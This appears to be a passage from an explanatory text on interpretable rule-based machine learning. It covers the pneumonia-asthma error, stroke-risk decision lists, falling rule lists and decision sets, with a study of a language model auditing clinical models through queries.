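The error was also visible in a model without rules. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the same patients. Such a model has a separate curve for each feature, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and adds up the contributions. Theirs also had ten terms for pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, but its graph for asthma also showed a lower risk. A reader could spot this as easily as in the rule and remove the graph from the model.

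### What a reader can miss

The additive model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, but they had not confirmed it. The 1990s researchers had missed both problems, even though they had readable models and physicians on the team.

Readers notice a rule that contradicts what they already know. The asthma rule is easy to catch because hardly anyone expects a lung condition to protect against pneumonia. The pregnancy example would be harder. Pregnant women are mostly young, so a rule that gave them a low risk might look sensible even if the low risk came from extra care. That rule would be just as dangerous as the one about asthma, but readers couldn't detect the problem from its wording.

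Readers can also explain patterns that may not be real. In the additive model, risk jumped slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might be due to changes in activity or health insurance at retirement, and the second to doctors treating patients over 85 differently. But they add that the jump at 86 may be an artefact of the model, and warn against reading any of the graphs as causal.

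Correcting an error takes knowledge that the model doesn't contain. *Interpretability, Then What?* sets the effect of asthma to zero and calls this edit conservative, since one could argue that asthma patients' risk should be higher than average. Zero is safer than a negative effect, but the edited model still adds no risk for asthma. Deleting a rule from a large decision set may not fix the error either, because other rules, such as one about wheezing, might cover many of the same patients and still predict a low risk for them.

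### Do people read predictions as causes?

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether explanations of predictions change what people believe about causes. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third also got an explanation for each of nine factors, for example that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

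Participants then rated whether people with an office plant earn more, and whether Tom should get one in the hope of earning more. Those who had seen the explanations were more willing to recommend such steps than either of the other groups, but they did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than the group that saw only the prediction did. So the explanations seem to have changed beliefs about what causes a high salary without changing beliefs about what correlates with one. The effect was fairly small, and it was absent for an advanced degree and for the choice between the public and private sector, which people already thought worth recommending.

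A second experiment with 271 people found the same effect and tested a remedy. Some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those, not causes. Among participants who read the note, those who saw explanations were no more willing to recommend the steps than those who saw only the prediction.

These explanations were IF-THEN statements about one person, whereas "IF asthma THEN lower risk" is a general rule learned from data. People may read it as causal too because its form is similar, but Tešić and Hahn didn't test this. They suggest that explanations with several factors might have a weaker effect than their single-factor ones. If that is also true of rules, people would be most likely to mistake the shortest, most readable rules for causal claims.

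People also draw conclusions about the model itself that an explanation doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), several participants saw that a feature's current value had lowered a prediction and inferred from this which way to change the feature, though the explanation didn't contain that information. They also assumed that a trend in one applicant's case would hold for other applicants.

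A warning would have helped a doctor who thought asthma protected against pneumonia, but it would not have fixed a hospital policy of sending home everyone the model rated as low risk. Under that policy, asthma would still have counted as protective, even if nobody read the rule.

### Finding the error without a readable model

A researcher can test even an unreadable model by entering the same invented patient twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the two predicted risks. Choosing which of many features to test is difficult, but language models can now do much of this work. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), GPT-4 still relied on a readable model, describing the graphs of an additive pneumonia model and looking for surprising patterns in one of them.

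In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether a language model could find such errors without the graphs. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. In eight copies, the flaw reversed the effect of a known risk factor, much like the asthma error. GPT-6 Astra could only submit invented patients and see the predicted risks. It audited each copy three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, including 21 of the 24 runs with a reversed factor. All three misses were on the copy with the weakest reversal.

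The need to catch a reversed risk factor is therefore no longer a strong reason to insist on rules. But the prompt told GPT-6 Astra which three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple script found all 24 flaws using a list of established risk factors that Liu and Yang had supplied. GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that were trivial or absent. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed, mostly because they described steps too small to count. Someone still has to judge which reports matter, as was true of the asthma rule.

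Liu and Yang also asked for relationships that a doctor would not expect, and checked them on patients who had joined the trial later. Only 11% of the 601 relationships from the unaltered models held for these later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. This check removes noise well, but it would probably not have removed the asthma rule, which would have stayed accurate for new patients as long as hospitals kept sending people with asthma to intensive care.

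## Stroke risk: reading an ordered list of rules

A decision list makes each prediction with a single rule, unlike the rule sets in the pneumonia study, which combined the votes of about 200 rules. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) uses a decision list to predict strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. Its method, Bayesian Rule Lists, favours short lists, and the list printed in the paper has seven lines. Even this list is harder to read correctly than it looks, because each line depends on all the lines above it.

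### Finding a patient's line

The data came from Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Of 12,586 patients, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within a year of their diagnosis with atrial fibrillation. The features were age, gender and 4,146 drugs and medical conditions recorded before the diagnosis. With some of the medical terms simplified, the list was:

```
IF paralysis of one side AND age > 60       THEN risk = 58.9% (53.8-63.8%)
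ELSE IF cerebrovascular disorder            THEN risk = 47.8% (44.8-50.7%)
ELSE IF transient ischaemic attack          THEN risk = 23.8% (19.5-28.4%)
ELSE IF narrowed or blocked carotid artery  THEN risk = 15.8% (12.2-19.6%)
ELSE IF altered consciousness AND age > 60  THEN risk = 16.0% (12.2-20.2%)
ELSE IF age <= 70                           THEN risk = 4.6%  (3.9-5.4%)
ELSE                                             risk = 8.7%  (7.9-9.6%)
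```

A cerebrovascular disorder in the records indicates an earlier stroke, and a transient ischaemic attack is a "mini-stroke". The THEN-parts give probabilities rather than classes. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, which show how uncertain each risk is if we take the list itself as given.

Take a 74-year-old woman with diabetes who once had a mini-stroke, but has no paralysis and no record of a cerebrovascular disorder. The first line that applies is the one about mini-strokes, so her risk is 23.8%. Her diabetes and the lines further down don't affect that figure.

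Many doctors use a score called CHADS₂ for the same purpose. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke, mini-stroke or blood clot. The woman scores three. If she also had high blood pressure, she would score four, but her risk according to the list would still be 23.8%, because the list doesn't include high blood pressure, heart failure or diabetes. Their absence from the list doesn't mean they are harmless, since the method looks for a few conditions that predict well together and leaves out others that add little.

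The list can also give odd results. A 55-year-old with paralysis of one side is too young for the first rule. Unless the records also mention one of the other conditions, this patient falls under "age <= 70", which has the lowest risk in the list. Many such patients probably do have a cerebrovascular disorder in their records, but a doctor would have to notice the ones who don't.

### How accurate the list was

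Letham and colleagues divided the patients into five groups, learned a list from four of them, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. They measured accuracy by AUC, as in the comparison of pneumonia models.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc, an extension of CHADS₂ | 0.677 |
| Single decision trees (CART and C5.0) | 0.704 |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 |
| Bayesian Rule Lists, one list | 0.756 |
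| Logistic regression with few features | 0.767 |
| Random forest, which combines many trees | 0.774 |
| Bayesian Rule Lists, average of many lists | 0.775 |

The single list was clearly better than the scores and the trees, and only about 0.02 below the random forest. The most accurate version averages the predictions of thousands of lists, so nobody can read it as a list.

The comparison with CHADS₂ somewhat favours the list, because the list was learned from the same insurance database that supplied the test patients, whereas CHADS₂ was calibrated on 1,733 other people. When Letham and colleagues analysed men separately, the list's lead shrank to 0.008 (0.738 against 0.730), much less than the variation between the five test groups.

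As with pneumonia, treatment may also have affected the risks. Doctors often prescribe blood thinners to patients with atrial fibrillation who seem likely to have a stroke, and the list can't reflect any prescribed after the diagnosis because its features only cover the period up to then.

### Learning a list one rule at a time

The traditional way to learn a list is sequential covering. The algorithm learns one good rule, removes every case the rule covers, including those it gets wrong, and learns the next rule from the remaining cases. It repeats this until no cases are left or the next rule would not be good enough. In the house example, it would learn "IF location = good THEN value = ok" only after removing the big houses in good locations.

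RIPPER, a well-known rule learner from 1995, adds a pruning step that shortens the rules afterwards. If there are several classes, it starts with the rarest, and the most common one becomes the default. Molnar uses it in *Decision Rules* to predict the sex of penguins:

```
IF body mass <= 3700 g AND bill depth <= 18.5 mm       THEN female
ELSE IF bill depth <= 14.8 mm AND body mass <= 5200 g  THEN female
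ELSE IF body mass <= 3850 g AND bill length <= 36.9 mm THEN female
ELSE male
```

This list is easy to read because the first three rules all predict "female". Their order doesn't affect the prediction, so a reader can read each one on its own. Only the "male" prediction depends on the other rules not applying.

Sequential covering is fast but greedy, meaning it picks the best next rule without considering how that choice affects later rules. Goessling and Kang (2015), in *Directional Decision Lists*, show how this can go wrong when the task is to tell from a final tic-tac-toe board whether player X has won. Eight rules are enough for a perfect list, one for each way to get three Xs in a row. But a greedy search started with rules for O's wins, because they improved the fit faster at first, and then got stuck describing all the draws. Keeping several candidate lists at each step would have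 helped only if there were more than 100.

Bayesian Rule Lists found all eight rules and classified every test board correctly, while the two tree learners reached 94% and 90%. But Letham and colleagues had set the method to favor lists of about eight rules with three conditions each, which matches the number and length of the correct rules.

### Learning a list by sampling

Bayesian Rule Lists first collects possible IF-parts. The FP-Growth algorithm finds every combination of feature values that is frequent enough and short enough. For strokes, Letham and colleagues required a support of at least 10% and allowed at most two conditions, which left about 2,200 IF-parts. FP-Growth doesn't need to check every combination, because a combination can only be frequent if each of its parts is.

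The method then looks for a good ordered selection from this pool. It judges each list by its posterior, the probability of the list after seeing the data:

`posterior ∝ likelihood × prior`

or, with the quantities written out,

`p(list | features, outcomes) ∝ p(outcomes | features, list) × p(list)`

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The likelihood measures how well the list fits the patients' outcomes. The prior measures how plausible the list was before anyone looked at those outcomes, and it makes the lists short.

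The user sets the prior with two numbers, λ for the expected number of rules and η for the expected number of conditions per rule. The prior probability of a list with m rules, not counting the default, is proportional to λᵐ/m!. With λ = 3, the value used for the stroke data, a length of three rules is 4.4 times as probable as six and over 270 times as probable as ten. The number of conditions follows the same formula with η in place of λ. With η = 1 and a maximum of two conditions, the probability that a rule has only one condition is about two thirds. All IF-parts of the same length are equally probable, so the prior does not depend on whether they make medical sense.

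The likelihood rewards lists that separate patients who have strokes from those who don't. A line that covers s patients with a stroke and f without one contributes the factor

`s! × f! / (s + f + 1)!`

Suppose a line covers ten patients, five of whom had a stroke. It contributes 5! × 5!/11!, or 1/2,772, to the likelihood. If another condition separated the two groups perfectly, each half would contribute 1/6, and their product would be 1/36, which is 77 times as much. If the condition had nothing to do with strokes, it might leave three strokes in one half and two in the other. Each half would then contribute 1/60, and their product would be 1/3,600, which is lower than before the split. A useless rule therefore lowers the likelihood as well as the prior. The risk printed in each line is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), where s is the number of patients who had a stroke and f is the number who did not.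 This is close to the observed share of strokes if the line covers many patients.

There are about 10²⁰ ways to choose and order six rules from 2,200 IF-parts, too many for a computer to score them all. The method starts with a random list and, at each step, proposes to move a rule to another position, add one from the pool or remove one. It accepts or rejects the change using a procedure called Metropolis-Hastings, which usually accepts changes that raise the posterior and sometimes accepts ones that lower it. The search can therefore leave a list that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. In the long run, it visits each list in proportion to the list's posterior. For the stroke data, the search took 50,000 steps in four of the five rounds and 100,000 in the other, and the method discarded the first half of the steps.

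Letham and colleagues narrowed the sampled lists to those with about the average number of rules and average rule length, then chose the one with the highest posterior. They did this because the list with the highest posterior overall might have been much shorter than most of the sampled lists. The search can't guarantee that no better list exists, though later algorithms can prove this for some problems.

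The method therefore chooses one list from many that may be nearly as good. The five lists for the stroke data shared many conditions, but another good list could match the same patient to a different rule, and the patient would get a different reason for a similar risk.

### The conditions that "else" leaves out

The third rule in a list means "not the first, not the second, and the third". In the stroke list, the full version of the line about mini-strokes is:

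```
IF transient ischaemic attack
   AND no cerebrovascular disorder
   AND (no paralysis of one side OR age <= 60)
THEN risk = 23.8%
```

The printed line has one condition, but the full rule has three. The last contains an OR because a rule with two conditions fails if either condition fails. Judged by length, the printed version looks simpler than it is.

Letham and colleagues also give a list for the passengers of the Titanic. Its first rule gives adult men a 21% chance of survival. The next rules give 44% for third class, 96% for first class, and 88% for everyone else. Taken by itself, "IF first class THEN 96%" is badly wrong, because the 96% applies only to women and children. An adult man in first class has a 21% chance. Letham and colleagues write that the list predicts death for some passengers because they were in third class, but this is only part of the reason. The third-class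 rule doesn't apply to adult men, who have a 21% chance in any class.

The clearest case is another of Molnar's penguin lists, which a faster version of Bayesian Rule Lists produced:

| IF-part, from top to bottom | p |
|---|---|
| weighs 5.1 to 6.3 kg | 0.083 |
| is a Gentoo | 0.873 |
| weighs 3.9 to 5.1 kg | 0.066 |
| has a bill 15.9 to 18.7 mm deep | 0.876 |
| every other penguin | 0.333 |

Molnar's text describes this list as predicting species, but species is one of its conditions. The number p appears to be the chance that a penguin is female.

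The line about Gentoos describes only those below 5.1 kg. Gentoos are the largest of the three species in the data, and their males are heavier than their females, so the top line removes most of the males. About half of all Gentoos are female, but a reader who looks only at the Gentoo line would conclude that 87% are. The next line leaves out Gentoos, though it looks like a statement about all birds of medium weight. A penguin of 4.5 kg has a p of 0.873 if it is a Gentoo and 0.066 if it isn't. Among Gentoos, p drops suddenly from 0.873 to 0.083 at 5.1 kg.

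The list has only four rules plus a default, each rule has a single condition, and the features are ordinary measurements. It meets all of Molnar's requirements for an interpretable rule model, but two of its lines are misleading when read without the ones above them.

### The smallest sufficient reason

A correct answer to "why this prediction?" is a set of facts that guarantees the prediction and contains nothing unnecessary. The rule that applied can have too few conditions to guarantee the prediction, as in the penguin example, or it can include unnecessary ones. The formal results on this problem concern lists that predict classes. The stroke list predicts classes if a hospital labels every risk above 20% as high.

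The 74-year-old woman with the mini-stroke is then at high risk, and the mini-stroke alone is a sufficient reason. The two lines above hers also lead to "high", so it no longer matters that they didn't apply. For a 65-year-old with none of the conditions in the list, the rule that applies is "age <= 70", and the prediction is "not high". But age doesn't affect this prediction, since the same person at 75 would have a risk of 8.7%, which is not high either. The sufficient reason is that the patient has had no paralysis, no cerebrovascular disorder and no mini-stroke, and none of these appear in the rule.

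Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give an example of a rule with both faults. Its conditions are facts 2, 4 and 6, but the correct reason consists of facts 3, 4 and 6. The rule includes fact 2, which is unnecessary because a later rule makes the same prediction without it, and leaves out fact 3, which is needed to keep an earlier rule from applying.

They also measured how much unnecessary information a person would collect with a simple manual method. The person writes down the conditions of the rule that applied and one failed condition from each rule above it. This always gives a correct reason, but often not a short one. In the worst dataset, about half of the conditions in the average explanation were unnecessary.

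A reason without unnecessary parts isn't always the smallest one. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, use this list as an example:

```
IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1 THEN no
ELSE IF x3 is not 1  THEN yes
ELSE no
```

If all three features are 1, the top rule applies, and its two conditions are a sufficient reason for "no" from which neither can be dropped. But x3 = 1 is also sufficient by itself, because it prevents the only rule that predicts "yes" from applying. The smallest reason is therefore not in the rule that applies. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) notes that the smallest reason is generally harder to find than one with no unnecessary parts, because finding it requires a search among all such reasons.

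Even the easier task, checking that some facts are sufficient, is hard for decision lists, because one has to make sure that no combination of the other features changes the prediction. With 20 other yes-or-no features, there are over a million combinations. Shortcuts may exist, but Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that no method is fast for every list unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The difficulty comes from the hidden negations. If every rule in a list predicts "no" and only the default predicts "yes", finding out whether anyone can get a "yes" means finding a case that fails every rule at once, and a list of this kind can encode any puzzle in basic logic.

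Marques-Silva and Ignatiev later proved that it can be just as hard to decide whether any change to a case would alter its prediction, which a person who asks "why not?" needs to know. Siala and colleagues left decision lists out of their study of rule models because these lists are difficult to explain.

These results describe the worst case, and short lists are far from it. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024) show that the problem stays hard even with a fixed limit on the number of conditions per rule. But if the list has few rules, an algorithm can efficiently find even the smallest reason, however many features there are. The number of rules therefore matters more than their length when explaining a list.

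Software also works well on long lists. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used CN2, an older rule learner, to train 360 lists of 6 to 2,055 rules on 72 datasets. For each list, the program took no more than 30 minutes to find every reason that had no unnecessary parts, for every case in the data. They deliberately left out methods that produce very short lists, so neither these experiments nor the later figures on unnecessary conditions show how well people could explain a list as short as the one for strokes.

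### Lists whose risk only falls

One can make lists easier to read by restricting their order. In *Falling Rule Lists*, Wang and Rudin (2014) require the risk to decrease from each line to the next. Their method builds the risks from the bottom up. It multiplies the odds in each line by a factor of at least one to get the odds in the line above, so the risk can't rise further down. They used it to predict which of 7,944 hospital patients would return within 30 days:

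| IF-part, from top to bottom | Patients | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| bed sores AND missed appointments | 770 | 33.3% |
| poor prognosis AND needs maximum care | 278 | 28.4% |
| poor condition AND missed appointments | 337 | 24.6% |
| bed sores | 308 | 19.8% |
| suicidal or violent thoughts AND missed appointments | 291 | 18.2% |
| needs maximum care | 477 | 13.8% |
| missed appointments | 1,127 | 6.0% |
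| mood problems | 1,325 | 4.5% |
| everyone else | 3,031 | 0.9% |

A doctor looking for patients with a risk above 20% only has to read the top three lines, because anyone who fits none of them has a predicted risk of 19.8% or less.

The order also makes each line true by itself as a lower bound. A patient who fits a line has a predicted risk at least as high as the one in that line, because any earlier line that applies gives a higher risk. For example, "IF missed appointments THEN the risk is at least 6%" is correct for every patient, without hidden conditions. This reading fails for the penguins, where a heavy Gentoo has a p far below 0.873.

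But the 6% describes only patients who missed appointments and had none of the more serious problems further up the list. The four lines that mention missed appointments cover 2,525 patients, and about 18% of these returned to the hospital, so the typical risk after missed appointments is higher than 6%.

Falling lists are also easier to explain when a hospital only distinguishes between high and low risk. *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (2017) uses a threshold to turn a list into a classifier with those two outcomes. Every line above the threshold predicts "high", so meeting the conditions of any one of them is enough for that prediction, though sometimes fewer of those conditions would do. A prediction of "low" still depends on none of the high-risk lines applying.

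The restriction reduces accuracy somewhat, depending on the data. For hospital readmissions, the falling list had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for logistic regression and 0.79 for a random forest. For spam detection, it had an AUC of 0.91, while both other methods reached 0.97.

Falling lists are also harder to learn. Goessling and Kang found that a greedy search often couldn't produce one of the desired length. They suggest a looser requirement, that the risk in each line only has to be higher than the average risk of everyone below it. A greedy search can always satisfy this, but the risk may rise further down the list, so a reader can no longer treat the risk in each line as a minimum.

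The stroke list is already close to a falling list. The rise from 15.8% to 16.0% is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure, and the rise from 4.6% to 8.7% at the end would disappear if the last rule tested for an age above 70 instead of 70 or below. The penguin list would need a bigger change, because its Gentoo rule depends on an earlier rule removing the heavy birds. In a falling list, the Gentoo rule could become "IF species = Gentoo AND body mass < 5.1 kg", which is longer but doesn't imply that nearly all Gentoos are female.

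## Interpretable decision sets: rules in no fixed order

A falling list still has an order. A more radical way to get rid of hidden conditions is to drop the order, so that each rule has to be right by itself. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, developed a method for learning such rules. One of their example sets, learned from medical records, includes these two:

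```
IF respiratory illness AND smoker AND age >= 50   THEN lung cancer
IF smoker AND body mass index >= 0.2 AND age >= 60 THEN diabetes
```

(The body mass index is not on its usual scale.) A reader can understand each rule on its own. But a 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a body mass index of 0.3 fits both, and the rules don't show which disease the model will predict.

### What the method rewards

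The method scores a whole set of rules at once, on seven counts. The ten houses in Molnar's chapter can show what these are. Take this set:

```
IF size = big      THEN value = high
IF size = medium   THEN value = ok
IF location = bad  THEN value = low
IF pets = yes      THEN value = low
```

| Aim | What the method counts | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Few rules | Rules | 4 |
| Short rules | Conditions in all rules | 4 |
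| Little harmless overlap | Houses shared by two rules with the same prediction | 3 |
| Little conflict | Houses shared by two rules with different predictions | 5 |
| Every class covered | Classes with at least one rule | 3 of 3 |
| Precision | Houses that a rule covers but gets wrong | 5 |
| Recall | Houses that at least one rule gets right | 8 of 10 |

The overlap counts add up over all pairs of rules, so a house can count more than once. The total score is

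`score = λ1 f1 + λ2 f2 + ... + λ7 f7`

where each f is the reward for one aim and each λ is its weight. If a count should be small, the reward is an upper limit minus the count. With 20 candidate IF-parts, for example, a set of four rules gets f1 = 20 − 4 = 16.

Recall is a lenient measure here because it counts a house if any rule is right about it, even when the model follows a different rule that is wrong.

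Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the parts of the score by removing them in turn, on records of about 150,000 patients who each had one of six diseases. Without the two rewards for brevity, the average rule grew from 3.2 to 6.9 conditions and the AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.64, so the shorter rules were somewhat less accurate. Without the reward for covering every class, the set no longer had a rule for myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer. Removing the overlap rewards hardly changed the AUC, which suggests that on these data overlap can be reduced with little loss of accuracy.

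### Choosing the rules

The method first collects every IF-part that fits at least 1% of the cases and pairs it with each class to form candidate rules. It then chooses a subset of these rules. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, but the score is submodular, meaning that a rule never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller set contained in it. For example, a second rule that correctly classifies the same houses as the first adds nothing to recall.

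This property allows an approximate search. The algorithm keeps a group of favoured rules, which starts out empty. It draws many random sets, in which each favoured rule has a two-thirds chance of appearing and every other rule a one-third chance, and uses them to estimate how much each rule raises or lowers the score. It then adds rules that clearly raise the score to the group and removes those that clearly lower it. When the group stops changing, the algorithm draws a final set. It runs this procedure twice, with different chances in the final draw, and keeps the better result.

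The expected score of that result is at least about two fifths of the best possible score. This guarantee is weak because even a set with no rules can meet it. With ten houses and 20 candidate IF-parts, each of the two overlap rewards starts at 10 × 20² = 4,000, while being right about every house adds only 10. If all the weights were equal, a set with no rules would get more than 99% of the best score.

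The quality of the rules therefore depends heavily on the weights. Lakkaraju and colleagues set aside 5% of the data and looked for the weights that gave the highest AUC on it. The rule set could have at most 15 rules, leave at most 15% of the cases uncovered, and had to include a rule for every class. On the medical data this produced 12 rules. Their AUC was 0.61, slightly above the 0.59 of Bayesian Rule Lists and below the 0.64 of a random forest, so none of these models was good at telling the diseases apart.

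### Forty-seven students and two models

Lakkaraju and colleagues then tested whether people could read the rules. They recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford, who already knew how AND, OR and ELSE work. Each student saw either a decision set or a list from Bayesian Rule Lists, both learned from the medical data, and answered twelve questions online.

Ten true-or-false questions were about the borders between the diseases. A typical question gave a few facts about a patient, such as a respiratory illness and smoking, and asked whether the patient was absolutely sure to have lung cancer. With the rule above, the answer is no, because the patient may be under 50. The other two questions asked for a short paragraph describing patients with a particular disease. Two evaluators marked each description as right or wrong. They agreed on 89% of the descriptions, and the analysis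 left out the rest.

| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers that were right | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per true-or-false question | 28 | 36 |
| Descriptions that were right | 81% | 17% |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

Students with the list often forgot that a rule applies only if no earlier rule does. Some also described one disease in terms of another, writing, for example, that a patient without lung cancer probably has depression. Students with the set made simpler mistakes, such as leaving out a condition or one of several rules for a disease.

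The difference in correct descriptions is far too large to be due to chance. The times and word counts are less certain, because only around eight descriptions based on the list were correct if the groups were about the same size. But the study compared two particular models that differed in more than their form. Different algorithms had learned them, so they contained different rules. On the medical data, the list also had no rule for two rare blood cancers.

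Even the claim that the set had shorter rules depends on how one counts conditions. Lakkaraju and colleagues print a sample set and a sample list. The rules average 2.6 conditions in the set and 1.7 in the list. But their measure also includes, for each rule in the list, the conditions of all the rules above it, which raises the list's average to 6.7. That count is reasonable for someone who wants to understand one rule fully, but it exaggerates the effort for someone who has already worked down the list to that rule.

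The questions also suited the set. To describe everyone with diabetes, a reader of a set can collect the rules that predict diabetes, whereas a reader of a list also has to account for the rules above each of them. Participants did not have to predict the disease of one fully described patient. The list might do better on that task, because its reader can stop at the first rule that applies, while a reader of a set has to check every rule in case two of them disagree.

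The marking may also have favored the set. To describe a list correctly, a student had to follow its ELSE structure, which settles every conflict between rules. The marking guidelines, as Lakkaraju and colleagues describe them, don't mention how the set settles conflicts, so a student could get full marks without knowing how the set classifies the 65-year-old smoker.

The study is good evidence that people describe a class more accurately when each rule applies independently of the others. It is much weaker evidence that decision sets are easier to read than decision lists in general. Testing that would require showing people the same predictions in both forms, or changing one property of a model at a time.

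### Three ways to value one house

The four house rules conflict too. For a medium-sized house in a bad location whose owners allow pets, the size rule predicts "ok" and the location rule predicts "low". A majority vote between these two would tie, but the pet rule also applies and predicts "low".

| Procedure | Prediction | Smallest reason that guarantees it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | low, by two votes to one | Bad location and pets |
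| Most accurate rule wins | ok, with 75% against 60% and 50% | Medium size |
| Lowest value always wins | low | Bad location (or pets) |

The rules are the same in all three cases, but the prediction changes, and so does the correct explanation. "Because the location is bad" is a complete answer if the lowest value always wins. It is incomplete under a majority vote, because a medium-sized house in a bad location without pets would get one vote each for "ok" and "low". If the most accurate rule wins, the location doesn't matter for this house. A buyer who asks why the model undervalued the house needs to know how conflicts between rules are resolved, as well as the rules themselves.

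Two of Molnar's ten houses fit this description exactly, but one has an ok value and the other a low one, so we can't tell from the data which procedure is right.

In their experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the rule with the highest F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). P is the accuracy of the rule, and R is the share of all houses in the predicted class that the rule covers. The size rule has P = R = 0.75, so its F1 is 0.75. The location rule has a lower P of 0.6 but covers all the low-value houses, so its F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 1/1.6, which is also 0.75, and F1 can't break the tie between the two rules.

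On the three datasets Lakkaraju and colleagues used, the tie-break or the default rule decided between 14% and 22% of cases. This means roughly one person in five to seven gets a prediction that the printed rules don't fully explain, though the researchers call this infrequent.

Conflicts can also arise between rules that explain another model. Anchors, a widely used tool, produces a rule that is supposed to be sufficient for a single prediction of any model. Siala and colleagues collected such rules for models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, between 3% and 8% could apply to the same person, so at least one rule in each of those pairs can't be sufficient.

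### The price of avoiding overlap

A set of rules without overlap would satisfy both Molnar and Lakkaraju and colleagues. Molnar would also accept a list, while Lakkaraju and colleagues prefer sets and only try to keep the overlap small. The two sources seem to want different things from a rule. Molnar's condition ensures that a single rule makes each prediction, which helps a person who asks about one case. Lakkaraju and colleagues want each rule to make sense without the others, which helps a person who asks what the model has learned about a disease.

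Decision trees already provide sets of rules that don't overlap. Every case follows exactly one path through a tree, and each path can be written as a rule. These rules are longer, because each needs enough conditions to keep it apart from the others. When Siala and colleagues analysed classification trees from scikit-learn, a popular software library, they found that an average of 33% of the conditions were unnecessary, meaning that dropping one would have extended its rule only to cases for which other rules already made the same prediction. The figure was 10% for trees optimised by a slower algorithm. A reader of either kind of tree may mistake these conditions for reasons for the prediction, when they only keep the rules apart.

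### Rules that may overlap if they agree

Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) argue in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* that most decision sets have an implicit order. If the rule with the highest F1 score or accuracy always decides the prediction when rules conflict, the set works like an ordered list wherever its rules overlap. This is harder to read than an ordinary list because the ranking isn't shown.

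They give two rules about flight delays. One puts the probability of a delay at 72% in winter with snow, and the other puts it at 35% for evening departures from a large airport. A flight that leaves a large airport in snow on a December evening satisfies both. If the snow rule ranks higher, the 35% applies only when the snow rule doesn't. *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning* (Yang, 2024) gives a medical example, in which a fever leads to a prediction of flu only if a higher-ranked rule, which predicts dysentery from blood in the stool, doesn't apply.

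*Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) introduced an alternative that does not rank the rules. If several rules apply to a case, the model pools all the past cases that satisfy at least one of them and uses each class's share of this pool as its probability. For the medium-sized house with pets in a bad location, the pool contains seven of the ten houses. Three have an ok value, three a low one and one a high one. The model therefore gives "ok" and "low" a probability of 43% each, which fairly describes what the data show about this house.

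The pool includes cases that satisfy only one of the rules, because using only those that satisfy all of them, though often more accurate, would in effect add an unprinted rule for the overlap, often based on very few cases. Pooling also steers the learning algorithm away from conflicting rules, which can make the pooled prediction inaccurate. Suppose, with invented counts, that the snow rule covers 100 flights (72 late) and the evening rule covers 300 (105 late), with 20 flights in both (15 late). The pool then has 380 flights, of which 72 + 105 − 15 = 162, or 43%, were late. The model would predict 43% for the 20 shared flights, although 75% of them were late. If the evening rule had also predicted about 72%, the pooled prediction would have been close to the correct figure.

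Yang and van Leeuwen prove that this holds in general. Compared with a model that knows the true probabilities in each separate region, the overlap adds a loss of

`P(both rules apply) × KL(true probabilities in the overlap ‖ probabilities in the pool)`

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and is zero only if they are equal. There are similar terms for the regions where only one rule applies. The loss is small if the overlap is small or the rules nearly agree.

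The algorithm looks for the rules that minimise the total number of bits needed to write down the rules and, given the rules, the outcomes. Conflicts between rules add bits to the outcomes and extra rules add bits to the model, so the user doesn't have to tune seven weights. In the flight example, adding "no snow" to the evening rule might reduce the total, and the rule would then state a condition that a list would have left implicit.

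The method and the unordered version of CN2, which averages conflicting rules, each had the highest AUC on 11 of the 31 datasets. On eight datasets, the method's rules didn't overlap. On most of the others, overlapping rules gave similar probabilities, but on three the probabilities differed noticeably. When Yang and van Leeuwen picked one of the applicable rules at random instead of pooling, the AUC changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. So a user could usually take any rule that applies as an approximate explanation. But AUC is an average over all cases, so switching rules can barely affect it and still matter to someone for whom one rule gives a probability of 30% and another 60%.

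The sets also aren't always small. A dataset on diabetes needed about three rules with two conditions each, while one on the handwriting of medieval copyists needed 156 rules. Yang and van Leeuwen judge readability by counting conditions and rules, so it is not yet known whether people read these sets better than ordinary ones.

### Accurate sets that explain few people

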